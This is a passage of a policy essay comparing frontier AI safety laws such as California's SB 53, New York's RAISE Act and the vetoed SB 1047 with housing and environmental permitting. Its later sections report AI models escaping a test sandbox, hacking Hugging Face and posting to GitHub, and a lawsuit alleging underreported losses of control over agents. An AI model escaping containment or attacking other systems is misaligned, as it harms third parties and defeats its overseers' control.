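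A large developer that breaks these rules, or its own framework, can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company big enough to owe it. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Employees who work on these risks can sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a danger. A judge can then order the company to stop retaliating, but such an order doesn't take the model off the market.

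SB 53 leaves older laws in place, and a determined opponent might try to use them. California's unfair competition law allows suits over unlawful business practices, but a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. Opponents of a building can sue under CEQA without showing such a loss. The attorney general could also ask a judge to enforce SB 53's duty to publish. The judge would most likely order the company to publish the missing report, and the company could end the dispute by doing so.

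The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) even reduces the number of governments that could say no to AI developers. It overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so a city like Berkeley can't create its own AI hearing.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, and signed amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Hochul had objected that the original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity," as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports, and the amendments brought it close to SB 53.

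The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, drops the general duty to take "appropriate" safeguards that Salib had defended. It uses California's thresholds for models, companies and catastrophes, and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The final law also dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It is stricter than SB 53 on incident reporting, giving developers 72 hours instead of 15 days. It also states that it creates no right for private parties to sue.

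One part of RAISE does look like a permit. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the cost of administering the law. The statement lists the company's name, its offices, its main owners and three people whom officials can contact. The company must renew it at least every two years. If a company doesn't file, a new office in the Department of Financial Services can, after a hearing, fine it $1,000 a day.

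A libertarian may dislike this because it is a condition on doing business. But New York's law gives the office no grounds for refusing a properly completed statement and doesn't require the office to reply. Complying is more like registering a company than getting approval for a building. The office can also write rules to carry out the law, including new reporting requirements.

Neither law currently works like a building permit. Because the penalties are so small, the more serious criticism is that the frameworks are useless.

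### The same steps for a building and a model

Suppose a builder wants to put up 200 apartments in a California city, on a lot that needs a zoning change. Meanwhile, a company with $5 billion in revenue is preparing to train and release a frontier model under SB 53.

1. The builder applies to the city and waits for planners to accept the application as complete. The AI company already has a framework on its website, so it starts training without applying to anyone. No outsider can stop either project yet.

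2. The city studies the building's effects and publishes a draft report. Neighbors can't end the project by commenting, but the city has to answer them, and their comments prepare the ground for a lawsuit. The AI company tests the model as its framework describes. It takes no public comments, and outside testers get involved only if the company brings them in.

3. The planning commission holds a hearing, and then the city council votes. **Outsiders can stop the building here** if they persuade a majority of the council, even if the environmental report found nothing seriously wrong. For the model, the decision belongs to the company's managers, who publish the transparency report and release the model the same afternoon.

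4. Suppose the council says yes. In most California cities, opponents who collect signatures from 10% of registered voters within 30 days can suspend the zoning change and force the council to repeal it or hold a public vote. **That is a second chance to stop the building, and a CEQA lawsuit is a third.** A bank may refuse to lend until the suit is over, so opponents can sometimes win by losing slowly. By this time the model is on sale. If the transparency report was missing or false, the attorney general can sue for a penalty.

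5. During construction, inspectors can halt unsafe work. A neighbor can call them, but they need to find a violation of a written code. If the model causes a critical safety incident, the company has to report it. SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services the power to recall the model.

Private outsiders therefore have three chances to stop the building but none to stop the model. Steps 2 to 4 could easily delay the builder by two years, while the AI company needs only the time to write its report, some of which it would have written anyway.

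Wiener's SB 35 gives some housing projects an easier route, though this building wouldn't qualify because of the zoning change. In cities that have fallen behind on their housing targets, a builder who includes enough affordable homes and meets wage rules can skip the discretionary vote and CEQA. For a building of more than 150 units, the city has 90 days to point out conflicts with its written standards. If it misses that deadline, the law treats the building as meeting them. SB 35 suggests that Wiener thinks a good permit has written standards and a deadline, and that officials shouldn't be able to kill a project by ignoring it.

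### Whether SB 1047 was a permit in disguise

SB 1047 is a harder case. The version that reached Newsom covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). It also covered versions of these models that another company had spent more than $10 million to fine-tune.

Some duties began before training. The developer had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It also had to keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. From 2026 on, an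 outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year.

The bill also barred developers from releasing a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. SB 53 has no such ban. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee singled out the ban when it summarized SB 1047 a year later. The ban is the best evidence for the accelerationists' view, because it required companies to keep some models off the market.

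However, the developer decided whether the risk was unreasonable and could release a model without anyone else's agreement. It had to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance, but the deadline was 30 days after release, and the model could stay on sale even if the attorney general never read the statement.

The attorney general could sue over a violation and ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The final text allowed such suits before a catastrophe, contrary to KQED's report. It limited the largest civil penalties to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, but it put no such limit on injunctions. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler 2024) explains that the amendments narrowed enforcement before harm occurred, but a judge could still have blocked a release before anyone was hurt if the attorney general showed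 that the company was breaking the law. Penalties could reach 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a $100 million training run.

Wiener's side thought the legal standard resolved the worry about permits. Early drafts required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, and Kohler notes that legislators replaced this with "reasonable care," the ordinary test in negligence cases. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi told developers that no one would have to "prove" anything or prevent every harm. In court, the attorney general would have had to show that a company had been careless.

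The earlier drafts were closer to a permit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* describes one that would have created a Frontier Model Division to review developers' yearly certifications and advise the attorney general about violations. The division would not have approved each release, but companies might have learned to check with it first. The draft also had a "limited duty exemption," which excused developers from many duties if they could rule out dangerous capabilities in advance. Amendments described in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1047* removed the exemption, and later amendments removed the division.

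That could have happened under the final bill too. Nobody could look up how much risk was unreasonable, and a company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars would want to know. Its lawyers might have told it to wait for state guidance, which a new nine-member board had to approve. Careful companies may seek permission even when a rule never mentions it. We can only guess how often this would have happened, because the bill never took effect.

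Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected to a different kind of deterrence. She argued that developers would not build on someone else's model if its maker might have to shut it down. The final bill limited the shutdown duty to models under their maker's control, which helped people who ran their own copies but not those who used the model through the maker's service.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He did not base his veto on any similarity to permitting, and he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* (Office of Sen. Scott Wiener), Wiener complained that the governor was saying the bill both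 went too far and didn't go far enough.

People can reasonably disagree about whether SB 1047 worked like a permit. It let one elected official ask a judge to stop a release, under a vague standard. But it didn't let neighbors, rivals or activists bring anything like a CEQA suit, and a company could go ahead if the state did nothing. That makes it more like product defect law than discretionary approval of housing. An abundance liberal who voted for it accepted some of the risks of permitting, mainly uncertainty, but did not create the kind of review that YIMBYs fight.

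| Rule | What triggers it | Must someone say yes first? | If officials are silent | Who can sue | What a court can do | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary housing approval in California | A project that needs a rezoning or another judgment by the city | Yes, the city | Usually no building, though some overdue applications count as approved | The builder, and opponents with a stake in the decision | Cancel the decision or order a new one | Months to years |
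| NEPA | A federal decision, including a permit or grant for a private project | The agency must finish its review before it decides | The project waits, but its sponsor can ask a court to set a schedule | People and groups whom the decision would harm | Cancel the approval or halt work | Up to one or two years by law, plus extensions and lawsuits |
| CEQA | A discretionary decision by a state or local agency | The agency must finish its review before it decides | The project waits | Almost any person or group that objected in time | Cancel the approval until the agency fixes its review | Up to a year for a full report, plus extensions and lawsuits |
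| Drug approval | Selling a new drug | Yes, the FDA | No sale | Mainly the company | Overturn the FDA's decision, or stop unapproved sales | About 6 to 10 months of review, after years of trials |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Training a model with over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | No | The company may release the model | The attorney general; employees over retaliation | Stop a release, award damages, and impose penalties of up to 10% or 30% of computing cost | Time for tests and safeguards, with no waiting period |
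| SB 53 | Training a model with over 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | No | The company may release the model | The attorney general; employees over retaliation | Impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Time to write the report |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same thresholds as SB 53, for models in New York | No, but large developers must have a statement on file | The company may release the model | The attorney general | Impose penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Time to write the report and file the statement |

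### Licenses and approval before release

Some proposals would create real permits. Under the federal training license that Saikat Chakrabarti wanted, a company would have to wait for an official's approval before training. Mandatory approval before release would also make the company wait, but at a later stage. Frazier's warnings about housing, including the one about understaffed agencies, apply directly to both.

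Supporters could borrow the design of SB 35 and give the agency written standards and a deadline, with automatic approval if it misses the deadline. The standards would be hard to write, because no one has a way to measure whether a frontier model is safe to release that is as settled as measuring a building's height. Salib's defense of broad legal standards works for a law that lets companies choose their precautions and be held responsible for them later, but it works badly for a license. An official who has to approve a model under a vague standard has the kind of discretion that YIMBYs spent a decade trying to take away from city councils. Automatic approval also gives up much of the protection that supporters want from a license, as the thalidomide case shows.

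Making a company wait for approval could still be justified if a mistake would be catastrophic and irreversible. People defended drug approval this way after thalidomide, and the same argument might justify requiring approval for a narrow class of models, such as those that can design a pathogen. But an abundance liberal who makes this argument is defending a permit. Even if they call the rule product safety, they have to explain why it won't cause the delays they criticize elsewhere.

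### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, went much further when they announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026. The bill has not become law. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, says the bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules. MeriTalk reports that the regulator would be a new cabinet-level agency.

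Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. One covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The first definition is very wide. Frontier models already match skilled people at many kinds of work, so whether the definition covers them would depend largely on how a court or regulator read "broad range." Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that the sponsors had not released the full text when they announced the bill.

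The ban is not a permit, because it involves no applicant and no review. It is closer to the treaties against biological weapons, and should be judged by whether the thing it forbids is bad enough to forbid. The comparison with permitting is strongest for the pause. According to the sponsors' summary, development would stop until the new agency was running and had both rules and a process for reviewing models. If Congress were slow to fund the agency, or the agency were slow to write its rules, companies would have to wait. Frazier's example of the California privacy agency that struggled to get started was a weak objection to SB 53, but it is a good objection to the pause.

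Neither sponsor is an abundance liberal in the sense that Wiener is, so the bill is not evidence that he is inconsistent. YIMBYs would strongly oppose a housing moratorium that lasted until a new department finished its plans, so an abundance liberal who endorsed the pause would have to say how long it should last and what would end it.

### When the government has to persuade a judge

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Unlike a licensing law, the bill would allow models by default. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon,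 a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control. Officials would have to go to court and get the order from a judge in Washington, DC, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine AI companies and their frontier models. The companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent danger of one of the listed kinds would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

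SB 53 also uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but to define the risks that a company must plan for and write about. In Anthropic's draft, they are part of what the government must prove before it can stop a release, along with showing that the danger is imminent.

This approach should be familiar to housing advocates. Under California's Housing Accountability Act, one of the laws YIMBYs use most, a city can reject a housing project that meets its written standards only if it shows a specific harm to public health or safety that no feasible measure would prevent. The burden of proof is on the city. Anthropic's draft treats models in much the same way, so it would be strange to call it red tape in the sense that CEQA is.

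Safety advocates had the opposite complaint. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that they thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He argued that Anthropic's bill might leave the government less able to prevent a dangerous release than it is now, and linked to other criticisms, including a post by Alex Bores.

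There is a good reason to make it easier to block a model than an apartment building. A city that wrongly approves a building can usually order repairs, and the damage stays in one place, but once a company publishes a dangerous model's weights, nobody can get the copies back. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, raised this risk of irreversible harm from open models when he defended SB 1047, according to Kohler. A judge who has to wait until the danger is imminent may act too late. An abundance liberal can therefore support the Housing Accountability Act and still reject Anthropic's burden of proof. But the further they lower that burden, the closer the rule comes to requiring a permit, and the more they need to explain who decides, by what standard and by when.

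## Whether modest safety rules grow into vetoes

Accelerationists can accept that SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't work like building permits today and still object to them, because environmental review didn't start out as a general veto either. They can argue that people should judge an AI law by what courts, agencies and later legislatures are likely to turn it into, and that abundance liberals should know from CEQA how harmful those changes can be.

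### How environmental review grew

When Governor Ronald Reagan signed CEQA in 1970, it required environmental reports on large government projects, such as freeways and dams. Neither Reagan nor the legislature saw it as a sweeping law, according to *Lawn-Sign Liberalism vs. Supply-Side Progressivism*, a review of Klein and Thompson's book in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. Then opponents of a private plan for condominiums and shops in Mammoth Lakes sued because Mono County had approved it without a report. In *Friends of Mammoth v. Board of Supervisors* (1972), the California Supreme Court sided with them, holding that a government acts when it issues a permit, so CEQA could apply to a private project that needed one.

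Almost every new building in a city needs a permit. In a passage that Reason discusses, Klein and Thompson quote a Sierra Club lobbyist who said the law now applied to anyone in business who was "putting two sticks of wood together." The legislature could have reversed the decision, but before the end of the year it wrote private projects into the statute, leaving out ministerial permits. In 1974 the court adopted the "fair argument" test for requiring full reports, which made them much more common.

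NEPA grew in a similar way. It requires an environmental impact statement only for "major Federal actions" that significantly affect the environment, and it gives nobody a right to sue. Judges let opponents sue anyway under a general law on agency decisions, and in 1971 a federal appeals court told the Atomic Energy Commission that it could not treat the statement as a formality. In 1977 President Carter gave the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, authority to interpret the law. Under the council's rules and the court decisions that relied on them, agencies came to review almost any action with an arguable effect on the environment. The council did not withdraw those rules until 2025.

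NEPA began blocking projects long before that. In April 1970, less than four months after it took effect, a judge stopped the government from issuing a permit for the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, and Congress had to pass a special law in 1973 to get it built. A techno-optimist essay, *The negative feedback loop that could 'doom' AI*, uses the pipeline as a warning about AI rules. It also blames NEPA for holding up a dam until 1979. NEPA did stop work on the dam for a while, but the later and more famous delay came from the Endangered Species Act, which protected a small fish in the river.

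Both laws used broad words such as "significant." Almost anyone could sue, so judges got many chances to decide what those words covered, and they often chose the wider meaning. A judge who found a gap in a report could also stop the project, which gave opponents a reason to keep looking for gaps. Agencies responded by writing longer reports, and legislators never voted for most of this growth in what the laws required.

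SB 53 also has some broad wording, and lawyers could argue over which risks are "foreseeable and material." But the law doesn't let a neighbor or rival sue over that question, and a company doesn't have to pull its model from the market because its report has a gap. An AI law could still grow, but probably not in the way CEQA did.

### Tabarrok's use of NEPA

Maxwell Tabarrok, a blogger who writes about economics and progress, made the comparison with NEPA before any state had passed a frontier AI law. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) accepted for the sake of argument that AI might threaten human survival, but argued that governments would still regulate it badly. He reasoned that politicians answer to voters in their own country and before the next election, while most of the damage from a catastrophe would occur abroad and after that election. They therefore have stronger reasons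 to protect well-organized groups and build weapons than to prevent a catastrophe.

Tabarrok took the environmental movement of the 1970s as the best result AI safety advocates could hope for. It won some of the most powerful regulations ever passed, and those regulations now obstruct the replacement of fossil fuels. By his account, NEPA has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms, and its paperwork hurts Terraform Industries, a startup that makes fuel with solar power, far more than it hurts Shell. He expected industries with good lobbyists to bend AI laws in the same way. He said many AI safety proposals would permit models "like NEPA permits construction projects." That fairly described the licensing schemes people were discussing in 2024, but it doesn't describe SB 53.

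A commenter called tlevin, a former libertarian, replied that Tabarrok had shown only that governments regulate badly by default. To show that a particular AI law would backfire, tlevin argued, Tabarrok needed to explain why NEPA was a better comparison than the Clean Air Act, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate accounting, or the bans on leaded gasoline and ozone-depleting CFCs.

The bans on leaded gasoline and CFCs were strict, but they did not turn into vetoes over other things. A chemist can measure how much lead a gallon of gasoline contains, so judges had little room to extend that ban to something else. When governments later extended the CFC treaty to related chemicals, they negotiated each change openly. AI laws have no equivalent of the chemist's measurement, so the bans are a less reassuring precedent than tlevin suggests.

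The Clean Air Act saved a great many lives, but its scope also grew. Congress added permits for large new sources of pollution in 1977, and the Supreme Court decided in 2007 that the act covered greenhouse gases. Sarbanes-Oxley is the closest of the four to an AI law, since it makes companies check and report on their own internal controls. The Securities and Exchange Commission estimated that the yearly report on those controls would cost about $91,000 per company, not counting outside auditors' fees. Large companies soon reported spending millions. Auditors and managers, not neighbors or activists, caused that increase, because they didn't know how much checking was enough and had good reason to fear doing too little.

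The comparisons suggest two different dangers, though they don't settle whether AI laws will grow. An AI law that lets outsiders sue could end up giving them a veto, as CEQA did, while one that requires audits against a vague standard could become as expensive as Sarbanes-Oxley without giving anyone a veto.

Another commenter, Mjreard, argued that politicians will regulate AI whatever safety advocates do, so the choice is between rules that include the advocates' best ideas and rules that leave them out. Tabarrok called this fair, but replied that advocacy for a narrow rule can still help bad ones, because people who learn to fear AI may support almost any restriction on it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI partly because he feared that large companies would capture regulation, took a view close to Mjreard's in the comments on Tabarrok's LessWrong copy of the essay, though he opposed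 boosting AI regulation in general. His minimal proposal was for companies to tell the public what their internal systems could do and to defend their safety claims in writing, which is close to what SB 53 later required. His maximal proposal was to move all research on human-level AI into a single United Nations project, so accelerationists can reasonably point out that the same person wanted both modest disclosure rules and central control of research.

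### Whether safety rules cost 1% or much more

A safety law can also slow companies down without giving anyone a veto, if complying takes enough time and money. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tried to estimate whether laws like SB 53 and RAISE could slow American companies enough to erase the country's lead over China, which he put at about ten times as much computing power.

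Alexander estimated the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do similar work at higher salaries. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train. At the lower figure, testing would add 0.1% to the cost. People at AI labs told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staffing and delay, and suggested a total ten times higher, or 1%. He guessed that the next round of demands, for outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1%. A 2% increase would reduce the American lead from 10 times to about 9.8 times.

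Rohit Krishnan answered in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. He agreed with most of Alexander's points but thought Alexander's calculation worked only if a company could keep safety work separate from everything else, which he believed no organization can do. Extra reviews and approvals slow everyone down, and he thought speed mattered enormously in AI. His example was Facebook's legal department, which had about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees. That is 2.5% of the staff, but he believed the department strained the business by far more.

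Alexander replied in the comments that he had already multiplied by ten to allow for this kind of friction, and that Krishnan was therefore counting it twice. Krishnan said he was happy to accept 1% or 2% as an insider's estimate of the extra cost, but he objected to Alexander treating friction as a tax. He saw it as a limit on how fast an organization can move.

Neither Alexander nor Krishnan had measured what they disagreed about. Alexander based his $25 million figure on his own estimates of two nonprofits' budgets, and the tenfold allowance on conversations with lab employees he didn't name. Krishnan later explained that he had pieced together the figure of 2,000 and that it probably included people who weren't lawyers. Even an exact count would measure the size of the department, not how much it slows down other employees. A social media company's lawyers also handle contracts, privacy,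 mergers and lawsuits, and most of that work has no equivalent in testing whether a model can help make a weapon.

Alexander is right that his allowance covers friction in principle, but whether it is large enough depends on how long the delay lasts. On a $25 billion training run, his 1% allowance is $250 million, which leaves $225 million after testing. If the run lasted a year, that would pay for a little over three days of idle computers. A rule that stopped training for a month would cost much more than Alexander allowed. But SB 53 doesn't make anyone stop training, and a company can keep its computers running while employees finish the report.

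The percentage also depends on how much the company spends. A company can reach SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations for far less than $25 billion. If it spent $250 million on training, $25 million of testing would add 10%, not counting the cost of any delay. SB 53 sets no minimum amount of testing, so the company could do less. If a future law set one, the company would lose that choice, and Alexander's estimate would be much too low for smaller developers.

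However, the leading labs already did most of this testing before any law required it. Krishnan himself wrote that they spend enormous sums on it. For those companies, the 1% figure better reflects the cost of taking safety seriously than the cost SB 53 adds, which should be lower.

Krishnan's more lasting point is that rules tend to accumulate. He called regulation a ratchet, citing finance after 2008 and aviation after the September 11 attacks. Alexander used the same attacks to argue for acting early. He expected governments to overreact if a small AI disaster caused a similar panic, so a cheap rule that made such a disaster less likely could spare the industry an expensive one. Both can be right about aviation, which had security rules before 2001 and got many more afterward. Krishnan conceded that most proposed regulations did not yet seem to have the effect he feared.

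### How a regulator could grow without lawsuits

In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, written while the legislature was still considering SB 1047, Dean Ball described another way an AI law could expand. He imagined working at the Frontier Model Division, which would have received developers' safety certifications under an early version of the bill. If catastrophes were rare, its employees would have little to do and would strongly want to prove their value.

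Suppose that many parents begin to teach their children at home with AI, and that public schools start laying off staff. Teachers' unions are powerful in Sacramento, and the division is the only agency that knows much about the models, so legislators ask it to look into it. The division can't regulate education, but it can reread the developer's certification and question whether the company has given "reasonable assurance" of safety. It might send a letter, ask for records or encourage a lawsuit. Grateful legislators might then give it more staff and wider powers. Ball added that the division could already change the computing threshold for modified versions of existing models, and so decide for itself how many companies it covered.

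Ball's scenario depends on vague wording like CEQA's, but not on angry neighbors or a judge who wants to expand the law. It is a good argument against the early version of SB 1047 but a weaker one against SB 53, because the legislature removed the division from SB 1047 and didn't include it in SB 53. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to review the law each year and recommend updates. Only the legislature can enact those updates. New York's law is closer to Ball's description because its new AI office can write rules and add reporting requirements.

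One of Ball's readers objected, as Alexander later did, that if a scandal broke out and no AI agency existed, legislators would rush to create one, under pressure from the same interest groups and with broader powers. Such a scandal came in July 2026, when California had a narrow law and no AI agency.

### The record since SB 1047

Until the summer of 2026, AI safety rules in California and New York mostly became weaker. SB 53 began 2025 as a bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute, and in July Senator Scott Wiener's office announced that he was expanding it to include transparency duties for the largest companies. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee then listed amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that caused harm.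 Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Governor Hochul's amendments weakened RAISE in much the same way. Apartment builders, by contrast, had no comparable success in weakening CEQA for decades.

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came in February 2026, about six weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety framework. It was the first model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The company denied any violation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). The case shows how much the right to sue matters. Opponents of a building can go to court under CEQA, but The Midas Project could only complain publicly after the model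 was released and hope that the attorney general agreed.

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 didn't require the company to report this to the state. The law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Wiener told KQED he still thought the law was strong, but the work wasn't done. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that in September Wiener said Newsom should have chosen the original, broader bill.

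After that the rules began to grow. On September 9 Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes one as setting criteria for approving independent organizations that assess AI systems. It says the other creates a registry of AI auditors by 2029 and bars anyone who isn't on it from carrying out audits that state law requires. Neither law, as Xinhua describes it, requires AI developers to get an audit. But if the state later required audits, it would already have a system for supplying auditors, and a registry that was slow to admit people could make them scarce, a problem YIMBYs would recognize from understaffed planning offices.

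On September 18 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). This is the best evidence so far for the accelerationists, because SB 53 was less than nine months old and the governor who had insisted on a modest law was already adding to it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, likewise write that the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter." They expect many governments to want to know that a model has passed appropriate safety tests before allowing companies to deploy it, which, taken literally, is premarket approval.

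These additions had a different cause from CEQA's expansion. The court in *Friends of Mammoth* had no new evidence that condominiums were dangerous, but Newsom acted after models had attacked another company, which supporters of AI rules had predicted and many opponents had called speculative. A law that becomes stricter because its subject turns out to be more dangerous is working as its supporters said it should. It may still become too strict, and Alexander and Krishnan would both expect that after a scare.

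### Old laws and new delays

The most forceful demands after the hack did not rely on AI safety laws. In August a group of states told OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that had led to the hack until the company could show that it could do such testing responsibly. *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (Arámburo and Khanna, 2026) reports that Alabama also opened an investigation. In their letter, the states asked for what YIMBYs object to, a halt until somebody proves that the project is safe. Narrow AI laws had done nothing to create or prevent that demand.

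California went further on November 16, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about interference with rights a community shares. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. Bonta seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant and wants the company to give up profits from the practices. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the Associated Press the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has found.

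The order Bonta wants matters more than the fines. He has asked a judge to make OpenAI end the alleged nuisance, and a judge who agreed might spend years supervising how the company tests its models. Public nuisance law has two of the three features that made CEQA grow, because its wording is extremely broad and a court can stop the activity. It lacks the third, because a private person in California can sue over a public nuisance only after suffering some special injury from it. An accelerationist who fears that judges will take control of AI development has more reason to worry about this doctrine than about SB 53. A detailed safety law could reduce the danger if it protected companies that met its standards from broader claims, but SB 53 doesn't offer that protection.

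The clearest delay on record was voluntary. OpenAI disclosed in July that it had paused an unreleased model after the model escaped its test environment and posted to the website GitHub. SB 53 didn't require the pause, and a company might reasonably take such a step without any law. The states' letter demanded a halt but was not a court order, and the judge in Bonta's case has not ruled on the order Bonta wants. No reported release has had to wait for California to read a safety report, and the law doesn't provide for such a wait. RAISE has no record yet because it takes effect in January 2027.

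There is much less evidence on cost. No developer seems to have published what it spends on complying with SB 53. OpenAI supported both new auditing laws and asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, which it would be unlikely to do if SB 53 had badly slowed its work. But large companies sometimes welcome rules they can afford and smaller rivals cannot. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed the auditing laws because they would add another state's standards to those industry already faces.

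SB 53 can also become weaker without any amendment. It makes a large developer follow its own safety framework, but the company may rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Companies can therefore reduce what the law requires of them by promising less, an option CEQA never gave builders. KQED cites a recent index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers.

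### What would predict growth

An abundance liberal who takes CEQA's history seriously should look most closely at who can sue under any new AI bill. If rivals, unions or activists can challenge a company's safety report, and a judge can hold back the model until the company fixes it, the bill's requirements will probably grow, however short the reports are at first. Another warning sign is an agency that can change its own thresholds, especially if it has little other work. A required audit is much riskier when a company needs the result before release than when auditors come once a year.

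A law with a fixed computing threshold can also come to cover more companies without anyone amending it. As computing gets cheaper, more companies each year will be able to train a model with 10^26 operations. SB 53 limits this by reserving most of its duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. If legislators removed the revenue test but kept the computing threshold, university labs and startups might eventually have to do the paperwork that lawmakers designed for companies like OpenAI.

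By 2028 SB 53 will have been in force for two years and RAISE for one. The Office of Emergency Services will have begun publishing yearly summaries of the incidents that companies report. Several developments would then be informative:

| What to watch | Evidence for the accelerationists | Evidence for the laws' defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | A court or legislature lets outsiders sue over safety reports | Only attorneys general and whistleblowers bring cases |
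| Releases | Finished models wait for an official or auditor to accept the paperwork | Companies still publish the report and release the model on the same day |
| Companies covered | Startups and universities take on the full duties | The full duties still apply to a small number of very large developers |
| Bonta's lawsuit | A judge decides which models OpenAI may train or test | The case fails, or the judge orders specific repairs to the company's security |
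| Newsom's order | Agencies create a general approval process | Agencies write testing or reporting standards with clear limits |

Higher fines or wider incident reporting would be weak evidence for or against the claim that modest safety rules grow into vetoes. Wiener openly wants a stronger law than SB 53, and reporting an incident like the Hugging Face hack would not let anyone block a model. Accelerationists would need to show that the new duties delay useful products or let outsiders delay them.

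Companies could make the evidence much better by saying why they delayed a model. If a developer postpones a release because of a serious flaw found the week a state report is due, both sides will claim that the delay supports their view. Legislators could help by giving each new duty an expiry date, so that its supporters would have to defend its results before renewing it. CEQA had no such date, and California didn't exempt most new housing in its cities until 2025.

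## Data centers: where the permitting argument does apply to AI

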